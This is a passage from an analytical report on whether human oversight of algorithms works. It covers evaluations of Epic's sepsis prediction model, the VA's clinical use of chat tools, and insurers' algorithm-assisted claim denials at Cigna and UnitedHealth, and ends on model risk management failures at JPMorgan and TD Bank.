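The Michigan study itself reports the figure of 183, as a weakness of the model. The 183 were patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time, and they made up 7% of all sepsis cases. Staff would have had to respond to alerts on about 38 patients for each of them. A hospital with enough nurses might still think that worthwhile. Epic's point about the threshold is weaker, because the area under the curve covers every threshold and would be 0.63 wherever the hospital set its alerts, though local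 tuning might have raised it. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis or cancer.

### How the definition of sepsis produced the gap

Sepsis has no single accepted definition, so anyone who tests a sepsis model must first decide which patients had it and when it began. Epic used billing codes to identify the patients and dated onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

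In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a doctor who worked on the Michigan study, criticised Epic's use of billing codes and clinicians' interventions to define sepsis. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so the codes are an unreliable guide to who was ill. A model built around clinicians' interventions learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. But the patients who most need an alert are those whose sepsis nobody has noticed. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies, and counted only the model's scores from before a patient met those criteria. Singh disagreed with Epic about what the model should predict, but did not accuse it of a mistake in its analysis.

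Changing the definition of sepsis can change a prediction model's apparent accuracy, even when the software and the patients stay the same. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three standard definitions to 198,494 patient visits in the Mass General Brigham health system in Massachusetts. A newer version of Epic's model had an area under the curve of 0.89 under the first definition (5,832 sepsis cases), 0.85 under the second (3,881 cases) and 0.94 under the third (2,366 cases).

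Timing matters even more. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at ten in the morning and orders antibiotics, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at noon. Epic's original model used antibiotics as an input, so the score might cross the alert threshold at half past ten. By the formal criteria, the model would have predicted sepsis an hour and a half early, but the alert would have come half an hour after the doctor suspected an infection.

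*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this affected the original model's results. The researchers used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The researchers calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the late scores.

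| Scores counted | Area under the curve | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians first ordered a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians had acted, the model was no better than chance. It had little to offer a doctor who did not already suspect sepsis.

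Part of the fall occurs because the hospital has fewer test results early in a stay, which would make prediction harder for any model. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and relied on vital signs, nurses' assessments and the patient's background. Its area under the curve also fell between the second test and the third, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop was about three fifths as large as that of Epic's model, so the shortage of early data probably accounts for much of the decline, and Epic's use of clinicians' own actions for some of the rest. The third test may also be too strict, because doctors sometimes order a blood test without suspecting sepsis, and a later alert could still have helped them.

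A hospital that calculated the figures in just one of the three rows, whichever it chose, could truthfully report in the federal survey that it had evaluated the model's accuracy on its own patients. A committee that saw only the first row would have had good reason to approve the model.

### The second version

Epic started work on a new version of its sepsis algorithm in February 2021 and released it in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company switched to Sepsis-3, an international definition based on failing organs and a suspected infection. The new version uses machine learning, and hospitals can train it further on their own records.

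The updated sepsis model is clearly better than the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. It still achieved 0.80 to 0.90 when only scores from before clinicians acted were counted.

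The new version still needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have needed an alert threshold of 14 and another a threshold of 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The model also can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the cases. The researchers identified suspected infections from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so the results classify anyone with untreated sepsis as not having it, including patients whom both the model and the doctors missed.

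Mass General Brigham tested the new version before deciding whether to use it. For more than five months in 2024, the software calculated scores for every adult patient but did not show them to clinicians. A silent test like this is a strong check because a committee can find out how a model performs on local patients before it affects any of them. The committee can also see whether the overall result holds for particular groups of patients. Dutta and colleagues found an area under the curve of 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Almost none of them had sepsis, and a model can classify most of them correctly without being much use on a ward.

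By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic's figures, reported by Wong, Currey and colleagues. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the first Michigan study. Some may have tuned it well or found that it suited their patients, but all of them could have read the published tests and asked Epic for the replacement.

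### Who switched off the alerts at Michigan

The University of Michigan's hospitals had turned off the original model's alerts in April 2020, more than a year before the first study came out. The hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision, according to the letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). Singh, who chaired the committee, co-wrote the letter.

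Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but Covid-19 had filled the wards with people whose fever came from a virus. Nurses complained about the number of alerts, which Singh recalled in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* had reached levels that "felt untenable". The committee stopped the alerts between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first Covid patient, by which time the invented hospital's committee might not have met.

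*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after the first Covid cases at Michigan and three other health systems. Its results matched the nurses' complaints: the number of patients fell by 35% as hospitals cancelled planned operations, yet daily alerts rose by 43%. The study did not measure whether the alerts were correct, and some of the increase may have been justified because the remaining patients were sicker. The committee had turned the alerts off without waiting to find out. This was reasonable because even correct alerts can do harm when nurses have no time to respond to them, and the hospital could turn the alerts back on later.

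The nurses could report this fault because the alerts kept interrupting them. The model also missed two thirds of sepsis cases, but a missed case triggers no alert, so it took researchers with access to thousands of records to find that fault. Staff complaints are therefore a good way to catch a model that raises too many alerts, but they are unlikely to reveal one that raises too few, such as the invented hospital's score.

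Finlayson and colleagues recommend that committees make it easy for clinicians to report problems and tell them what happened as a result. They also want committees to watch for changes themselves, including changes in technology. For example, a routine update to the record system can alter the meaning of a measurement that a model depends on. IT staff would often be the first to know about such an update, but hospitals in the federal survey named them less often than any other group as accountable for evaluating models.

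Finlayson and colleagues wrote that the committee had decommissioned the model, but Michigan was using the original version for live alerts again before it moved to the new one in November 2024. By then, Michigan's own researchers had published both unfavourable studies. Medical guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis, and Wong, Currey and colleagues explain that the hospitals in their study depended on these models for care and could not turn them off for a silent comparison. A committee with full authority to withdraw a weak tool may still keep it because it has no better replacement.

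### Chat tools that nobody classed as clinical

Other tools never reach a committee as clinical systems. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health service for veterans, gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools that they may use with patient information: its own VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Clinicians paste in details about a patient and ask for a summary or a draft medical note.

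The department's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), examined this practice in its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). The inspectors could not establish how common it was because the department had no way to measure it. But they found an internal app where staff shared prompts, the instructions they give the chat tools. Of the 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes.

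Federal agencies must take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, including AI that serves as a main basis for decisions that significantly affect health. The department put Ambient AI Scribe, a tool on trial that listens to appointments and drafts the notes, in this category. The scribe therefore got testing before launch, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, staff training and additional human oversight. The department did not require these precautions for the chat tools because it had not classed them as high-impact, even though staff were using them to write the same kind of note.

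The department's AI leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine. VA OIG rejected the comparison because chat tools, unlike search engines, compose new text that can end up in a patient's record. The department seems to have classified the chat tools by their general purpose and the scribe by how clinicians used it. Erpenbach's proposed review of a system's current role would have revealed the difference.

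This was partly deliberate. One AI leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to minimise unnecessary bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". In a 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office had told agencies to remove needless requirements that hold back innovation, but also to take precautions in proportion to the risk. In practice, the lowest level is the clinician who reads the draft, and the experiment with AI-written messages to patients showed that doctors can miss a lot.

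The department would have struggled to find an error that got past the clinician. Patient records did not show which notes AI had helped to write. The inspectors searched the department's safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none. This is weak evidence that the tools were safe, because the reporting form had no category for AI and staff might record a wrong dose as a medication error without knowing that the mistake began in a chat tool. The department's National Center for Patient Safety had asked for an AI category in 2025, but nobody had made a formal decision. The centre's lead on AI had met only once with the office responsible for digital health to discuss AI.

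The review does not identify any patient who came to harm, and it could hardly have done so because the notes could not be traced. Its estimate of the danger relies on outside research, including a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5% of the output was invented. The researchers judged that 44% of those inventions could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The department had no comparable figure because it did not evaluate its staff's prompts or the tools' output. The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents, but they evaluated their standardised prompts first and checked the results against the originals.

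### The department's response

VA OIG had warned the department in January 2026, five months before the full review. The department then gave the patient safety centre a place on its AI assessment subcommittee and began planning an AI category for safety reports. In May, the Under Secretary for Health accepted the inspectors' recommendations to consider giving the chat tools the scribe's safeguards and to include AI in existing safety programmes, but accepted only "in principle" the third recommendation, to define the permitted clinical uses and who oversees them.

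The target date for all three is April 2027. The department has promised guidance on testing before launch, monitoring, training and penalties for inappropriate use. These plans would fix much of what the inspectors found, if the department carries them out. However, the two offices that had encouraged clinicians to use the chat tools, the National AI Institute and the Chief AI Office, jointly lead the working group that will write the guidance. They know the tools best, but they would also be judging their own programme. The patient safety centre, which has less reason to defend the tools, takes part through the subcommittee.

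### What the Joint Commission recommends

The Joint Commission, which accredits the department's medical facilities and many other American hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI. It has seven elements, which VA OIG lists in its review:

- a formal structure for governing AI
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- continued monitoring of quality
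- voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events that involve AI
- assessment of risk and bias
- education and training for staff

The guidance addresses several of the failures described above. Better reporting of safety events would have given the VA's patient safety centre something to investigate, and monitoring might have led more hospitals to question Epic's original model. But a hospital could monitor that model faithfully and still report an area under the curve of 0.87 if nobody checked whether the scores had come in time to be useful. The guidance also doesn't list the authority to withdraw a tool as a separate element, although that authority mattered most at Michigan in April 2020. The two thirds of hospitals with an AI committee already have at least part of the first element, whether or not the committee can stop a tool from being used.

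A committee could show its authority by publishing how many tools it has refused, changed, restricted or withdrawn. Such counts are hard to find, and the federal survey had no question about them. Outsiders know about Michigan's decision because the committee's chairman and his colleagues wrote about it in medical journals.

The number of refusals would be hard to interpret by itself. If a committee refuses nothing, it may be a formality, or departments may have learned not to propose weak tools. It would be more informative to publish the reason for each change or withdrawal and how long the committee took to act after the first complaint. At Michigan, complaints about the surge in alerts led to action in less than a month.

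## Who decides when a health insurer's doctor approves an algorithm's denial?

A health insurer can save money when its software wrongly marks a claim for refusal, whereas a hospital gains nothing when its software misses a case of sepsis. It is therefore more important for the person who signs the insurer's refusals to be independent than for a clinician who uses the hospital's software.

### Where the doctor comes in

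American insurers review whether to pay for treatment at up to three points. In prior authorisation, the patient's doctor asks the insurer to agree to pay before treatment begins. In a continued stay review, the insurer decides whether to keep paying for a patient's stay in a hospital or nursing facility. In claims review, it decides whether to pay a bill for care the patient has already had.

An insurer may deny a claim because the plan does not cover the service, and staff without clinical training can decide that. It may also deny a claim because it considers the service medically unnecessary, but many states require a company doctor, called a medical director, to review the claim first. Regulators told ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, that they expect medical directors to examine the patient's records and use their own expertise.

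Insurers generally say that their software can approve a request but never refuse one on medical grounds. The medical director then sees only requests that the software or more junior staff have declined to approve.

### A hundred hours for 300,000 refusals

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which the insurer Cigna had used for more than a decade. PXDX relied on a fixed list of which tests and treatments Cigna accepted for which illnesses, not on machine learning. If the codes on a bill matched the list, the software could approve payment; otherwise, it marked the claim for refusal and passed it to a medical director. Former employees said that these doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

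According to Cigna's internal records, its doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, less than a third of what one full-time doctor works in two months. At that average, only a few claims could have been reviewed carefully. Spending two minutes on each of just 1% of the claims would have used all 100 hours, leaving no time for the other 297,000. Spending one minute on every claim would have taken 5,000 hours, or two months' work for about 15 full-time doctors.

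Cigna had a financial reason not to hire them. According to former executives, a refusal that goes through a nurse and then a doctor can cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, which it went on to do. It estimated that it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. On those figures, a real review would have cost more than it saved, and Cigna would have done better to keep paying the claims.

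Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings and denied that the system lets doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It also pointed out that these reviews take place after treatment, so a refusal does not stop anyone from getting care. The reporter Maya Miller agreed in a PBS interview that the system automatically approves claims that match the list, but ProPublica could not establish how many.

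Alan Muney, the doctor who led the work on PXDX, said the list identified unneeded or even harmful care that Cigna had a right to refuse. A doctor's review adds little when a rule can settle a claim, but the list could not settle whether a particular patient needed a test. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though van Terheyden could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second Cigna doctor had evidently consulted the records, so more information alone did not correct the mistake.

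If the former employees' account is accurate, the people who wrote the list decided these claims, and the medical directors only signed the denials. Cigna allowed more time for prior authorisations, which its dashboards listed at four minutes each in early 2022, according to a later ProPublica article reposted by the campaign group PNHP. Debby Day, a former medical director, said colleagues had told her they could not do the job well in that time. Cigna called Day a "disgruntled" former employee and denied that its policies encourage refusals, according to Newser.

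### A forecast of when the patient will leave

UnitedHealth's nH Predict is used earlier in the process, and its influence is harder to see. It is used in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. The government pays insurers a set amount for each member, so an insurer keeps more if its members use less care. Stays in skilled nursing facilities after hospital are an obvious place to save. Under traditional Medicare, the average stay cost about $14,650 in 2022, compared with about $1,900 for 30 days of nursing visits at home.

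UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages these stays. Its tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient will need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry. The tool also forecasts how far the patient will recover and how much help they will need at home.

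UnitedHealth Group gives its own account in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use nH Predict's forecast to plan for the patient's return home and to help set the date of the next review, though they remain responsible for the schedule.

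The review date matters even if every medical director ignores the tool and judges each case honestly on the day it arrives, because the tool's forecast helps determine that date. Suppose a patient's need for daily skilled care is borderline for two weeks. A forecast of 17 days may prompt a review near the start of that period, whereas a forecast of 30 days would have left the patient in the facility until the end of it.

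### What the plaintiffs allege

In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that the company used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors to refuse coverage. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, at 91. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

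The health news site STAT reported that internal documents set clinical employees a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that employees who missed the target risked discipline. For a patient with a forecast of 17 days, 1% is about four hours, so the goal presumably applied to an average across many patients. Even then, a coordinator who gave one patient an extra week would have to cut a week in total from other patients' stays. The goal matters even though, as UnitedHealth points out, coordinators cannot refuse care, because they do choose between approving a longer stay and referring the patient to someone who can end it.

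### What the Senate investigators found

*Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives the share of prior authorisation requests that UnitedHealthcare initially refused. The report is based on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS.

| Type of request | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
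| All care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All care in facilities after hospital | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities only | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The federal regulator collected only the figure for all care, which barely moved.

These findings don't show what caused the refusals. A connection is plausible because 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed skilled nursing requests for UnitedHealthcare. But the table counts requests for admission, while Lokken's coverage ended during a stay. A company presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement. UnitedHealthcare told the investigators that the document was wrong if it implied the tool decided admissions. In the lawsuit, UnitedHealth Group says coordinators have not used nH Predict in any part of prior authorisation since May 2023, which suggests that they used it before then.

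Refusals can also rise without any algorithm. Humana's refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions in which the company stressed to its reviewers how much these hospitals cost. The investigators could not tell how much Humana used automation to refuse requests.

A rise in refusals can be hard to interpret. Minutes from UnitedHealthcare describe an early 2021 test of a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. Reviews became faster and refusals more common. The minutes attribute the extra refusals to evidence against treatment that the original reviewers had missed. That may have been a real improvement, but a fair test would also look for missed evidence in favour of treatment.

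### What the court will decide

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims are for breach of contract and of the accompanying duty of good faith. They are based on UnitedHealthcare's statement in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The company could therefore win by showing that doctors made the decisions, even if those decisions were bad.

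The plaintiffs may still learn a good deal about how independent those doctors were. In March 2026, the Minnesota federal district court's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to produce documents on coordinators' and medical directors' pay and performance reviews, on the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and on whether nH Predict was designed to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce its internal AI Review Board's documents about the tool, which it had called irrelevant, but not the tool's data, rules or source code. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent everyone affected, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027.

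### Nine in ten appeals

The best-known number in the case is a 90% error rate. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, it comes from the plaintiffs' claim that about 90% of appealed refusals were overturned, while only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong.

The error rate among all refusals could be far below 90%, because people who appeal may have the strongest cases and may send in records that the first reviewer never saw. An insurer may also give way because a dispute costs more than the treatment. But many patients are too ill to appeal or do not know how, and their cases may be just as strong. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX refusal.

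Figures for the whole of Medicare Advantage leave the share of wrong refusals almost as uncertain. In 2023, insurers refused 3.2 million prior authorisation requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed about 10% of all refusals. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anything from about 10% to about 98%, because about 88% were never appealed.

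A sample of all refusals, whether or not anyone appealed, avoids this problem. The federal health department's inspector general sampled refusals from 2019 and found that 13% of the refused prior authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules, as the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations notes. At that rate, insurers would have wrongly refused about 85,000 requests that year. The sample covered many insurers and services, so it does not give an error rate for nH Predict.

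An insurer can also lower its reversal rate without making better decisions for most patients. In late 2022 and early 2023, UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to be appealed. They said the aim was to make the correct decision early. If the company corrected only those cases, fewer appeals would succeed, but patients who never appeal would be no better off.

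### Laws that require a clinician

Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a licensed doctor, or another health professional competent in the clinical issues, may find care medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The act covers algorithms and other software as well as AI, so it would apply to a fixed list like PXDX. Signing 50 denials without opening a file would break it. On paper, then, the reviewer must be informed, but the act sets no minimum time for a review, and the reviewer may still work for the insurer.

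Other states word their rules differently. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial made on medical grounds individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas bars automated systems from making such a denial "wholly or partly", and its insurance commissioner may inspect how companies use them. Nebraska forbids denials based solely on AI. A doctor's quick signature might satisfy Nebraska's rule, much as it can satisfy Europe's restriction on "solely" automated decisions. Arizona's rule requires more of the doctor, but independent judgement is difficult to enforce if the doctor's employer sets speed targets.

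These laws would do little for patients like Lokken, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) told insurers in February 2024 that AI may help to predict a patient's length of stay, but they must base decisions on the individual's circumstances. The Senate investigators objected that CMS had not explained how to keep the prediction from influencing those decisions. Experiments on automation bias suggest that such influence is a real danger.

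### The federal pilot

In January 2026, CMS brought AI-assisted prior authorisation into traditional Medicare through the WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot. It covers selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031. A private technology company in each state uses AI to review requests. A licensed clinician must sign off before the company formally refuses a request, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

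Early figures from Texas suggest that the clinicians do more than sign off on refusals. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests were approved at first, and 84% after doctors reviewed the rest. Doctors therefore reversed about 22 of every 38 initial refusals, or 58%, which they would not have done if they were approving refusals in batches. The reversals also mean that the initial screening was a poor guide to what doctors would accept. The figures do not show whether the remaining 16% of requests deserved refusal.

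The reviewers' independence is less secure. Under CMS's rules, a company may receive a payment, adjusted for quality, for each claim it refuses in a prepayment review. Patients and their doctors also have little recourse. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a provider who is refused authorisation can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim, at the risk of never being paid. Few providers are likely to take that risk for an expensive procedure, so WISeR's appeal figures may be as poor a measure of its mistakes as UnitedHealth's are.

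## Has model risk management given banks control of their models?

A bank can lose its own money when a risk model is badly wrong, so it has a stronger reason than a health insurer to want its models checked. American regulators have asked for such checks since at least 2000, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on validating models. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve published the much broader *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 11-7. It shaped how American banks oversaw their models for the next fifteen years.

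### How a bank is supposed to check a model

Suppose a bank wants a model to predict which loan applicants will repay. SR 11-7 covers any method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into numerical estimates, so it applies equally to machine learning and to older formulas. The bank first enters the model in an inventory, because nobody can check a model without knowing that the bank has it. The inventory lists the model's purpose, its inputs, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible for it and the dates of past and planned checks. The developers then document their choices and test the model, including on extreme inputs, to find out where it stops working.

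People who did not build the model, and who have no stake in the answer, then validate it. Validation has three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness:** the validators ask whether the design makes sense. They check, for example, whether the data came from borrowers like this bank's applicants, and whether a small change in one input produces an implausibly large change in the estimate.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** they check that the inputs are still accurate, that nobody has altered the code without permission and that the model still suits the bank's customers. They also study overrides. If staff often override the model, or if their overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs rebuilding.
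- **Outcomes analysis:** they compare the model's predictions with what happened, using a period that the developers did not use to build it.

If validators find serious faults, the bank should reject the model or allow it only under very tight limits until someone fixes them.

SR 11-7 divides model risk management among three groups, which bankers call the three lines of defence. The business unit that uses a model owns it and is responsible for its performance. Risk staff arrange the validation and may restrict the model's use. Internal auditors check that the other two groups are doing their jobs, without repeating the validation.

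The guidance doesn't leave oversight of models entirely to the business unit, because people who use a model have little reason to question results that favour them. It also proposes an unusually practical way to check whether validators have any influence, which is to look for cases in which the bank changed a model, or how it used one, because of their findings.

### The London Whale's new model

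Less than ten months after the regulators published SR 11-7, JPMorgan Chase approved a new risk model for its Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of the bank's excess deposits. Traders in the unit's London office had built a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs what happened from emails, recorded telephone calls, interviews and the bank's internal review.

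The model calculated value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day in ordinary markets. At the 95% level that JPMorgan used, losses should exceed the figure on about one trading day in twenty.

In mid-January 2012, the London trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million for four days in a row. The bank's written policy required the unit to start reducing its risk immediately unless senior managers granted an exception. On 23 January, the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, raised the limit to $140 million until the end of the month, each replying "I approve" to an emailed request. The request mentioned that a new model would soon reduce the unit's VaR by 44%. Dimon told the investigators that he could normally make such a decision in "seconds", relying on his risk staff.

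The new model halved the portfolio's measured risk, from $132 million to $66 million. The unit's own limit was normally $95 million, so the same portfolio went from above the limit to below it. The bank considered lowering the limit to $70 million to suit the new model, but never did. By the end of March, the traders had tripled the portfolio's face value, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

A model that gives a lower estimate of risk may still be the better model. JPMorgan's analysts thought the old model overstated the risk, and the bank denied that it had made the change to let traders take more risk. Validation is supposed to establish whether the new model is better. JPMorgan's Model Review Group found operational and mathematical problems and asked for plans to fix them, with completion dates. It then approved the model without any dates, and nobody completed the plans.

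The reviewers also did not compare the new model with the old one. Banks normally run the two side by side for several months, and SR 11-7 recommends comparing both with actual results. According to findings from the bank's review, reproduced on the website Calleam, the Model Review Group thought the comparison unnecessary because the new model was more sophisticated. The group relied mainly on test results from the unit that wanted the model.

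A few months of reliable results would have been enough to reveal a large error. If a model's VaR figure is half the true value, and daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, losses will exceed the figure on about one day in five instead of one in twenty. Over 60 trading days, that means about 12 such losses instead of three. But the unit lacked the historical data for a thorough test, and its current results were misleading because traders were valuing their contracts at prices that understated their losses. By 16 March, they had reported losses of $161 million for the year. At prices in the middle of the market range, the losses would have been $593 million.

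Patrick Hagan, who had developed the model, also ran it. He told the investigators that he never received enough money for a database and had to enter data into spreadsheets by hand every trading day. The calculations contained mistakes, one of which probably halved the model's estimate of how much prices were moving. JPMorgan returned to the old model on 10 May, the day it told investors that the portfolio had lost about $2 billion since the start of April. According to the SEC, the American securities regulator, the bank still described its disclosure controls as effective in its quarterly report that day.

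### More than 330 breaches

VaR was one of five measures with limits or warning levels. The unit exceeded these on all five measures, more than 330 times in total between January and April. Staff responded mostly by criticising the measures.

One limit covered the portfolio's sensitivity to credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand from riskier borrowers. The unit exceeded it by 100% in January and by more than 1,000% in mid-April. When an OCC examiner asked about it, the unit's senior risk officer, Peter Weiland, replied that the bank would replace the limit with "something more sensible and granular". Another measure indicated in February that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a very bad year, and a risk manager called the figure "garbage". The actual loss was almost the same. The match is partly coincidence, because the measure estimates a rare worst case, not the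 likely result, but it was a correct warning that the portfolio was dangerous.

The bank also calculated one loss warning in a way that hid the worst losses. The unit was supposed to get extra attention if it lost more than $70 million over one, five or twenty days. When staff added up the five-day loss, they left out any day that had already exceeded the one-day threshold. Suppose the portfolio lost $15 million on each of four days and $100 million on the fifth. It would have lost $160 million, but the five-day figure would be only $60 million. The bank said that counting the bad day again would penalise the unit twice, but an OCC examiner told his supervisor that this made no sense.

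All five requirements for effective oversight were missing to some degree:

| Requirement | What went wrong at JPMorgan |
|---|---|
| Information | Spreadsheet errors, flattering prices and incomplete loss totals made the risk look smaller |
| Competence | The unit had no chief risk officer in 2011, and the one appointed in January 2012 was still learning the job |
| Authority | Weiland did not think it was his job to enforce the limits |
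| Time | Reviewers hurried the new model through while the unit was over its limit |
| Independence | Risk staff answered in practice to Ina Drew, who ran the unit and supervised its top traders |

Hundreds of accurate warnings reached people who could have acted on them, so the lack of information was not decisive. Drew eventually acted, ordering the traders to stop on 23 March. This was real control, but it came after the portfolio had tripled, and the unit kept its existing positions. The OCC had also received routine reports of the breaches and notice of the new model, but it asked no questions at the time.

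JPMorgan had already tried to make the unit's risk staff more independent. In 2009, under pressure from regulators, it changed the organisation chart so that Weiland reported to the bank's chief risk officer instead of to Drew. Weiland later told investigators that this had not really made a practical difference.

SR 11-7 was still new, so JPMorgan may not have finished adapting to it, but the case shows a weakness in the guidance's practical test of validators' influence. JPMorgan changed its model after a review, but it did so at the request of the people the model was supposed to restrain. Anyone who counts such changes also needs to know who requested them and whether they tightened or loosened the limits.

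### TD Bank's unwatched transactions

Unlike JPMorgan, where managers ignored warnings, TD Bank set up its monitoring system so that most transactions could never trigger a warning. American law requires banks to look for signs of money laundering. TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the country, did this with software that used about 40 fixed rules, without machine learning, and sent suspicious transactions to analysts. In October 2024, the bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to break anti-money-laundering law and to launder money, and agreed to a detailed account of what had happened.

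According to the Department of Justice's *TD Bank N.A. plea agreement* (2024), parts of the bank's programme "appeared adequate on paper". It had a qualified officer in charge, written policies, an oversight committee and internal auditors. The boards of the bank's American parent companies received briefings, and under one board's policy, members were to challenge what they heard. But between January 2018 and April 2024, the software did not examine 92% of transactions. These came to $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value. Many of them were low-risk, but the bank had not systematically reviewed its decisions to exclude them since 2008.

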